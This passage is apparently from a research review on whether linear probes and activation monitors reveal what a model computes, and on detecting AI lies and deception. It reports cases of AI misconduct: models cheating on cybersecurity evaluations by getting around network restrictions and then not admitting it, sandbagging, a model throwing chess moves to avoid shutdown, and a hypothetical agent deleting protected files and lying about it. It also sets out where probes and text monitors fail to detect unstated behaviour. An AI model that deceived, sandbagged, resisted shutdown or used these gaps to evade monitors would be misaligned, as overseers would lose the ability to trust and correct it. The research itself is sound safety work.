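This sets the hidden state to its average value along $d$ and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction. One removal may not be enough, because a new probe could find the property in another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated these steps on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

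They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
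| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified where phrases began with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not worsen word prediction. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property worsened word prediction, though a sample of six is too small to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

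The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the test, in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Earlier layers may also have used the information before it reached the last one. If removing a property doesn't lower accuracy, the model didn't need that property at that point for that task.

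### What can go wrong with a removal

Removing too much from a hidden state can make an unused property look important. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase detailed part of speech, and removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the method on three tasks and found that in two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. With two newer and more precise removal methods, this did not happen in any of the three tasks.

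A property the model uses can look unimportant if an experiment removes too little of it from the hidden states. Jayabahu removed a truth probe's direction from Gemma 2 9B, and the model's answers didn't change. But a new probe still recovered the truth bit perfectly from the altered hidden states, so the model could still have been using it. Even removing up to eight directions didn't fully eliminate the bit, and Jayabahu rightly draws no conclusion about whether the model used it.

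*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on both problems. Completeness, $C$, measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, $S$, measures how well it preserves other properties. (This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Both range from 0 to 1, and the overall reliability is

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45. Completeness and selectivity tend to trade off because, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains, more powerful interventions can cause more collateral damage, which might be the real reason for a change in behaviour. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness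 for its own method on a set of language tasks with Llama 3 8B and a much smaller model. But it calculates selectivity with another set of probes, so it doesn't measure damage that those probes don't test for.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Researchers can use the probe's direction as a steering vector instead of removing a property. They also need to test random vectors of the same length, because any large enough change to the hidden states can disturb a model.

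Jayabahu found that a less accurate probe supplied a better direction for steering. He steered at layer 32 in a version of Gemma 2 9B with instructions to deceive rivals, and measured the share of truthful answers on rival trials where the true bit was 1. Steering along the direction of the probe trained on both ally and rival trials moved that share between 37% and 52%. Steering along the direction of the less accurate probe, which was trained only on ally trials, moved it between 16% and 93%.

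Neither result shows that the model uses a representation of the truth. Jayabahu added the same push on every trial, so the push could just have made the model favour the answer "1", which was true in those trials. In the game with an inferred bit, pushing Qwen2.5-14B along the ally-trained direction made truthful answers more common when the bit was 1 and less common when it was 0, as expected if the push favours one answer regardless of the bit.

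Decoding and steering can also give different results about where in a model a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe on the full hidden state was essentially perfect at every layer, but steering had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, a probe worked only in certain layers, and steering along a single direction had no effect in any of them.

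A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, which they instructed to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

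Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed about 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the team ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

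Part of this gap comes from the ranking method. A feature can have a large weight in the probe but rarely be active, in which case it hardly affects the probe's score either. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the score, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the largest weights. Removing 16 shared features didn't make the model more honest, since 86 of 800 answers switched from true to false and only 4 from false to true.

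### Can an intervention create the effect it seems to discover?

A successful intervention seems like strong evidence that a model uses a direction, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

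A probe could read the input perfectly from $h_1$, even though $h_1$ has no effect on the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but a probe would learn nothing from it because it is always zero. The input reaches the output only through $h_3$.

Suppose a researcher patches the network along a single direction $v$, halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, replacing only the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part from another run. The input is 1, and the other run's input is 5. The patch changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5. This happens because the patch uses a difference in $h_1$, which the network ignores, to change $h_2$, which the network does not normally use. The researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude that the network stores its input along $v$.

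Makelov and colleagues argue that this also happens in real models. They gave GPT-2 sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to a person the model has to name. The model finds the right answer, Mary, partly from the order of the names. The team searched the neuron activations of one feed-forward network for a direction that carried this order. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. But patching all of that network's neuron activations slightly increased the preference, which would be strange if the network supplied the information. When the team left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the network's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

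Patching along a direction in the residual stream made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the direction in the feed-forward network.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), researchers who had developed the search method object to the word "illusion". They apply the same test to $h_3$, the direction in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. They remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, patch from 5 into 1 along the remainder, and get 1.8 instead of 5, so even the correct direction would count as an illusion by that test.

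This calculation depends on the remainder being shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full output of 5, but so does rescaling the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, because rotating the coordinates can make the two directions swap roles. Evidence for an illusion therefore has to come from real models.

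Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that the model's preference for a name can fall by half when the name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, which doesn't change what the model writes. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a job over several components, so a component that supplies half the effect matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. They say a direction should be fitted to many examples and tested on others, because one fitted to a single pair may only insert the desired answer.

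The two teams agree that GPT-2 stores the order of the names in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found there succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the one in the feed-forward network. The teams disagree about whether to call the feed-forward direction an illusion or the result of an unsuccessful search, but neither thinks it shows where the model normally stores the information.

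If the engineers shift the coding agent's hidden states along their file probe's direction and the agent stops deleting protected files, they have found a way to control it. To show that the agent normally relies on that direction, they must also patch in values from its ordinary runs, check that the whole component has a matching effect, and repeat the test on tasks not used to find the direction.

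## Can activations reveal anything that the text does not?

In principle, an ideal reader could work out everything in a model's activations from the text the model has processed. Real monitors are far from ideal, so activations can still be useful, but only a comparison with a good text monitor can show whether they are. For example, even if the engineers' probe for protected files never makes a mistake, a text monitor could get the same information by reading the sentence in the prompt that protects each file.

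### The information limit

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a short proof of this limit. Let $O$ be everything the model has received when the monitor checks it, including the system prompt, user messages, tool results and its own output so far. Let $A$ be the model's activations, and let $Y$ be whatever the monitor should predict, such as whether the coding agent will delete a protected file. The weights are fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations, and $A = f(O)$.

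The claim is that

$$I(Y;A\mid O) = H(Y\mid O) - H(Y\mid O,A) = 0$$

Here $H(Y \mid O)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows the text, and $H(Y \mid O,A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the activations. Their difference, $I$, is the information that the activations add. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose any particular text $o$. The activations it produces can only be $f(o)$.
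2. For someone who knows $o$, the activations therefore rule out no possibilities, and the probability of each value of $Y$ stays the same.
3. This holds for every text, so the two uncertainties are equal and their difference is zero.

The same reasoning applies to alarms. Suppose a probe raises alarms according to a rule $h(A)$. A text reader can use $h(f(O))$, which gives the same result in every case. The best possible text monitor therefore makes no more mistakes than the best possible activation monitor. It may make fewer, because a hidden state from one layer can leave out information in the text.

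Random sampling doesn't change this. A randomly chosen token may affect whether the agent deletes the file, but the activations before the choice don't contain the result, and afterwards the token is part of the text.

### Why a real monitor can still gain

To use the rule $h(f(O))$, a text reader has to compute $f$, which amounts to running a copy of the model and reading its activations. The proof allows this because it doesn't limit what the reader can compute. Neither a person reading a transcript nor an ordinary text monitor can do this.

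Suppose an agent is instructed to delete a file only if 8,633 is a prime number. The prompt contains enough information to determine that the file should be kept, since 8,633 is 89 × 97, but a text monitor that is bad at arithmetic can't predict whether the agent will delete it. If the agent has already computed the answer, a probe might be able to read it from a hidden state.

A probe may also need fewer labelled examples than a text classifier trained from scratch. The classifier has to learn what words mean as well as which requests are dangerous, whereas the probe uses hidden states for which the model has already done much of the interpretation. Gao accepts that activations can save data or computing power in this way. To claim such a saving, however, researchers need to measure how each monitor improves with more training data, or compare the two with the same resources.

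Alternatively, the text monitor may not see all of $O$. If a company hides the system prompt from the monitor, the agent's activations can reveal something about it, because the prompt is part of the agent's input. The activations then add information, but showing the monitor the system prompt would remove the advantage. Gao therefore requires anyone who claims a gain of this kind to state what the text monitor couldn't see.

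Someone who reads only the text may also lack information about the model's weights. Gao's proof takes $f$ as given, but an auditor who doesn't know whether training has given a model a hidden goal is uncertain about $f$. For example, two versions of a model might give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, one because it doesn't know the answer and the other because it is hiding what it knows. Nobody could distinguish them from that text alone, but their activations might differ. This is the best theoretical case for looking inside a model, although it doesn't show that any existing probe can detect the difference.

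### What a fair comparison requires

A high AUROC shows that a probe can extract some information from the activations, but that information may already be obvious from the text. Showing that activations are worth using requires an activation monitor that beats a strong text monitor given the same material at the same moment.

Without these conditions, the probe could outperform the text monitor even if activations reveal nothing that the text does not. If the probe reads hidden states that depend on the system prompt and the text monitor sees only the user's message, the advantage may come from the system prompt. If the probe runs after the agent has written a plan and the text monitor runs before, the advantage may come from the plan. And if the text monitor is weak, a better one might close the gap.

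The strongest text monitor isn't always obvious. Gao cites benchmark results in which classifiers based on word counts beat language models acting as judges. Researchers should try several kinds of text monitor, choose the best on validation data, and compare the probe with that one.

Researchers also need to account for related test cases. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 500 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Gao asks researchers to group related cases when they calculate the uncertainty of a gain.

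A probe that performs worse than the text monitor can still catch episodes that the text monitor misses, so researchers should also test whether using both monitors together works better than using the text monitor alone. Because the combination may raise more false alarms, they would have to adjust the thresholds so that the combined false-alarm rate is no higher than the text monitor's.

Other researchers have proposed a measure called the black-to-white performance boost. According to Gao, it also compares monitoring that has internal access with a black-box monitor. Gao calls a gain in such a comparison "restricted predictive value" because it holds only relative to the text monitors the researchers tried. Such a gain doesn't show that the activations contained privileged information or revealed a hidden intention, but it can still matter in practice. Gao reports that activation monitors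 substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of four settings.

### When probes detect what the text already states

Probes can score well by picking up statements that a text monitor would also find, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform or a chain of thought in which the model says it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests for this problem in sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out tokens that contained textual evidence of the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. This kind of filtering is already standard when evaluating monitors that read a model's output, so probes evaluated without it had an easier test.

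Filtering may not remove everything, because if a model has already processed an instruction to underperform, attention can carry information about it into the hidden states of later words. The researchers also trained model organisms that show a behaviour without mentioning it in their outputs.

| Behaviour | AUROC without filtering | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
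| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing. A simple calculation shows how a probe that can't recognise unstated sandbagging could nevertheless reach 0.89. Suppose a share $v$ of the sandbagging cases contain an explicit statement and no honest case does. The probe ranks the explicit cases above all others and orders the rest at random. Its AUROC is then

$$v + \frac{1-v}{2}$$

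If $v$ is 78%, this comes to 0.89. Take away the statements and it falls to 0.5.

These experiments are good evidence that unfiltered scores can greatly exaggerate what linear probes add to the text. They don't prove that the hidden states contained no information about the unstated behaviour, because a different kind of classifier might have found it. Training also changed the model organisms' hidden states, so the missing text may not account for the whole drop. And a text monitor might have done just as badly on the same material. To learn whether the probes add anything, researchers would need a text monitor's results on the filtered cases.

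### Misleading queries

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text classifiers on the same material, but it studied how models use tools, not safety. It sorted queries into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether the model needs outside information, whether it has to do any processing, such as a calculation, and whether it has to change something, for example by making a booking.

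The team trained linear probes on 1,600 queries, using four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The team also trained three text classifiers on the same queries. One counted words and pairs of words, another also counted short sequences of characters, and the third used a separate neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers.

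To see which methods relied on superficial clues, the team tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. One query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model has to check a live inventory, but the answer is in the query. Depending on the model, the probes got 43 to 52 more queries right than the best text classifier, a lead of 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points.

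The probes have a large advantage, but only over simple classifiers. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 predict the labels of each misleading query from the text, without seeing the proposed labels, and kept only the queries that passed this check. A strong language model can therefore apparently classify these queries from the text alone. This is reason to doubt that the probes would beat a strong text monitor, although Sonnet's success isn't a fair score because it helped select the queries.

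Choo and colleagues also prompted the four models to classify queries themselves, giving them four worked examples. On the main test of 920 queries, the probes got all three answers right between 92.5% and 94.78% of the time, and the models' written classifications were substantially less accurate. The team concludes that a model's hidden states can give access to information that doesn't reliably appear in its written answers.

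This is a useful warning against treating a model's answer as a complete record of what it has computed. However, the probes learned from 1,600 labelled queries, while the models saw only four. Some labels also depend on conventions that a reader might not guess, such as counting "find a hotel" as a request for information even if the user probably wants to book a room. A fairer test would train a language model on all 1,600 queries and have it answer from the text.

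### Probes and larger text monitors

A language model can be a much stronger text monitor than a word-count classifier, but *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) points out that running one on every request can take a prohibitive amount of compute. A probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed.

On a fixed budget, this difference can determine which monitor is better. Suppose a text monitor catches 80% of the unsafe requests it reads, but the company can afford to run it on only a tenth of all requests, chosen at random, so it catches 8% overall. A probe that runs on every request and catches 60% of the unsafe ones would be far more useful, even if everything it detected was also in the text.

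Companies can also use a probe and a language model together. Oldfield and colleagues describe earlier systems that save a lot of computing power by having a probe decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. Because the probe decides some cases alone, such a system could catch a request that the language model would have approved.

OpenAI's probes, by contrast, can only refer activity to a text reviewer. If they pass on 90% of unsafe episodes and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the system catches 72%, leaving aside the random checks. The probes make monitoring cheaper, but they can't help catch an episode that the reviewer would dismiss.

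Oldfield and colleagues also try to get more out of the activations. Their classifier adds products of activations to the weighted sum that a linear probe uses. With products of two numbers, its score is

$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

where $z$ is the average hidden state over the prompt's tokens and each $w$ is a weight. The products let the classifier respond to combinations that no single number reveals. It computes the linear part first, and adds products only if the probability of harm is still uncertain, for example between 0.2 and 0.8.

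The team tested the method on four models with up to 30 billion parameters, using a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. On some models, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. This is evidence that a linear probe can miss information that the activations contain. But the team compared the method only with other probes, so the results don't show that it found anything a strong text monitor would have missed.

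### If models write down less of their reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that text monitors did far worse when they could see only a model's actions and final outputs than when they could read its chain of thought. Most frontier reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and longer chains of thought made monitoring easier. The comparison included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, which newer models have since overtaken, so it can't show how easy the latest models are to monitor.

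More recent assessments are less encouraging. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

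In an informal comment on the May report, Jordan Taylor, first author of both reports, gave his personal view that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for instance by reading their chain of thought. But he also thought that today's conditions might be easy compared with future ones.

UK AISI's cybersecurity tests show that a model's written reasoning can leave out its cheating. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the institute ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. Often they didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought, and some wrote hardly any reasoning for the action. When the institute asked them about it, they both identified their wrongdoing and called it wrong less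 than half the time.

However, UK AISI found the cheating through manual review and a language-model monitor, so the text, which includes the record of the models' actions, still contained evidence of it. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. An activation monitor might catch those attempts or miss them too, and researchers would have to run both monitors on the same episodes to find out.

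The information limit still holds when a model writes less, because its activations are still a function of the text. But the model carries out some steps only in its layers, so a text monitor has to reconstruct them. For example, the monitor can easily check the multiplication if the model writes that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but it has to find the factors itself if the model skips that line. Activations could therefore become more useful for monitoring as written reasoning gets shorter.

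Developers can also try to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's report, found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger model's capabilities and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason also helped, particularly when it could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies helped too. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies consider monitorability when they decide how to develop and deploy models, because technical and commercial pressures could otherwise make it impossible to monitor the models' reasoning.

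If those efforts fail, developers can't assume that existing probes will work in their place. The linear probes for sandbagging did little better than chance on models that never mentioned what they were doing, and *Loss of Oversight* includes activations among the evidence that could degrade. Anthropic already examines the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs of evaluation awareness, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a model may not put this awareness into words. A monitor meant for such cases needs testing on examples where the model gives no written sign of what the monitor is supposed to detect.

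## Can a probe tell when a model is lying?

Probes can detect some lies very well, especially lies that resemble those they were trained on. No experiment has shown that a probe can recognise lying in general, partly because it is hard to establish when a model is lying.

### Falsehoods, lies and strategic deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not the speaker wants to mislead anyone. Suppose the coding agent has deleted a protected file and tells the user that every protected file is intact. The agent is lying only if it believes that the file is gone. If the deletion command wrongly reported an error, the agent may be mistaken instead.

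*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. The agent would be strategically deceptive if it denied the deletion to stop the user from checking the backups. It could also deceive the user for that purpose without lying, by truthfully reporting that its code passed every test and leaving out the deletion.

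These definitions attribute beliefs to a model, which is controversial. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict its behaviour. For example, if the agent tries to restore the file from a backup, that is good evidence that it believes the file is gone. A chatbot that only talks provides less evidence of its beliefs, because it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

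### Why lies are hard to label

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need cases they already know to be honest or deceptive. A person can tell whether a passage is about cats by reading it, but to tell whether a reply is deceptive, they need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack such cases because they can't label replies with enough confidence.

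One difficulty is that behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A bluffing poker player is trying to change what opponents believe, but a stick insect, whose body fools predators, is not. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the insect. To find out, researchers would have to vary what Alice knows and see whether the model adapts.

Another problem is that researchers often get models to lie by giving them a part to play, and a model that treats the prompt as fiction may be no more deceptive than an actor on stage. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had so much trouble getting it to drop the claim that they think its belief had changed.

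A response can be mislabeled as a lie even when the label seems clear, as a case with the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B shows. A user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help create a bioweapon and a wrong answer would make the project fail, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Choosing the wrong letter for a question the model normally gets right looks like lying. Gemma often chose the wrong letter but then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's goal, which suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

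Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was inclined both to refuse and to follow the instruction about the single letter, and gave a wrong letter as a compromise. They also consider that it may have been trying to deceive the user but couldn't suppress the disclaimer. The example comes from an early version of a dataset whose creators have since made it less heavy-handed. A detector that didn't flag Gemma's reply would have counted as missing a lie, though it might have been right.

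Wrong labels limit the score that any detector can get. Suppose a share $e$ of the replies labelled as lies are honest, and the same share of those labelled as honest are lies. A perfect detector gives every real lie a score of 1 and every honest reply a score of 0. If a researcher draws one reply from each group, the reply labelled as a lie scores higher with probability $(1-e)^2$, and the two tie with probability $2e(1-e)$. Since ties count half, the detector's AUROC is

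$$(1-e)^2 + e(1-e) = 1-e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector gets only 0.9.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by using only cases where the model's chain of thought states its intention to deceive. But a text monitor could catch those cases too, and a detector that does well on them may still miss deception that the model never writes down.

### Training a probe with contrasting instructions

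Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, did not need to find natural lies for their training data. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method instructs a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same sentence, such as a statement about the blue whale, as the model's reply in both cases. They train a linear probe to tell from the hidden states which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe can't learn to check whether the sentence is true.

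The probe can't succeed by recognising the words of the reply, because they are identical under both instructions. But an instruction to deceive and an intention to deceive always occur together in this data, so we can't tell from the labels which one the probe detects.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe in scenarios that *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes as spontaneous deception. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it isn't allowed to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets of this kind, and the researchers reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

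Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it left the AUROC unchanged but lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, so an alarm based on the probe would have missed about a quarter of the deceptive replies.

The trading scenario also has the role-play problem because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha, so Smith and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about more deliberate deception from detecting the model's lies there. Other researchers found that probes of this kind often flag fiction, which suggests that they partly detect made-up content.

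### Does one probe recognise different kinds of lie?

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. With the original instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984, when the model had been told to convince someone of a falsehood, to 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly.

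The team then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, factual sentences, layer and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of sentences accounted for only 2.5%. This suggested that probes might do better with instructions about a particular kind of deception, so the team wrote pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, evasion and concealment.

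| How the team chose the probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on separate validation cases | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The 0.797 overstates how well the probes would work in use, because the team chose each probe after seeing its test results. In a fairer test, the team generated examples of all 16 kinds of deception and used the probe intended for each. The intended probe beat the original probe in 12 cases but was among the best three of the 16 in only eight. Specialised instructions therefore help, but the resulting probes aren't very specific to the kinds of deception they are named after.

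In one example from MASK, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues guess that the original probe flags true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

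Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies. They found that both probes and a method based on follow-up questions were close to chance in many settings, according to Cooney and colleagues. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues label replies by comparing what a model says under pressure or instruction with what it says otherwise. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that an instructed reply counts as a lie if the model gives a wrong answer about a statement it normally judges correctly.

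In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of the benchmark's settings to find out why probes fail. They trained linear probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, adding examples of outright fabrication to the usual training data. They read the hidden states about a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the layers. For comparison, they trained another probe on half of each setting's own cases and tested it on the other half.

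| What counts as a lie | AUROC of the general probe (early, late layer) | AUROC after training on the same setting (early, late layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity on instruction | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of dangerous information | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

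An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing. Mislabelled cases probably don't explain it, since a perfect detector would score that badly only if about 87% of the labels were wrong. Moustafa and colleagues infer that, inside the model, a denial of dangerous knowledge looks like the opposite of an ordinary fabrication. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from its training data to detect something other than lying, which happens to be more common in the honest replies to dangerous questions.

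The high scores in the last column don't show that the model has a signal for lying either. A probe trained on a single setting can use anything that distinguishes the model's honest replies from its lies. For example, if most honest replies about dangerous information admit to having it, the probe only has to distinguish admissions from denials. These probes also read the hidden states after a follow-up question, while the general probes read those from the reply itself.

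Moustafa and colleagues found no easy way to improve the general probe. More flexible classifiers helped only in some settings. When they switched to Gemma 2 27B and replaced its hidden states with sparse autoencoder features, the results were about the same or slightly worse. They also tried adding omissions or exaggerations instead of fabrications. Each kind worked best in some settings, and a mixture of all three was never best. They didn't test for statistical significance, so the smaller differences may be noise.

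### Would a model's own lies make better training data?

In much of this work, researchers train detectors on sentences they have inserted into a model's output. The model might not process these sentences as it processes its own lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, by collecting mostly lies that models had generated themselves. They used 12 settings and about 200,000 examples from eight model families.

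In one setting, a prompt tells a model that it will be shut down and deleted if its chess rating rises above 1,200. The model then chooses the worse of two moves and stands by its choice when a user asks it to reconsider. Hopkins and colleagues also recorded models' answers to factual questions in a neutral context, then pressured the models to answer differently. GPT-5 reviewed the apparent lies with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the wrong labels concerned sycophancy. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed a model's answer at random, but the original labelling had counted every change towards that opinion as deceptive.

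The study's detectors were fine-tuned models rather than probes. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they themselves had lied in it, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training data. On new kinds, the fine-tuned models reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it.

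Using models' own lies therefore didn't solve the problem, and neither did adding more kinds of lie to the training data. A detector trained on a setting where a model falsely claims to be unable to do something worked well on the chess setting, which involves another such claim, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned superficial features of each setting. However, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, so the text contained enough information to detect them.

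### Lies from training

A more demanding test uses model organisms, in this case models trained to lie. Their prompts contain no instruction to lie, which a probe could detect instead of the lie itself. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it without any belief about the sky's color. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

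The researchers therefore made 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They wrote a system prompt describing a secret behaviour, such as adapting replies to a user the model believes is female while denying that it knows the user's gender. They collected the model's responses under this prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and deleted the prompt. Then they trained Qwen on the responses. The resulting models mention the secret in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

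To check that the models had learned more than scripted answers, the team gave them unfamiliar tasks where the secret would matter. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb is "allé" for a man and "allée" for a woman. The models based on the newer Qwen used the gender they had learned in 78% of such tasks. Even a model that had fully learned the gender would have scored below 100%, because many of the tasks had acceptable answers that didn't depend on gender.

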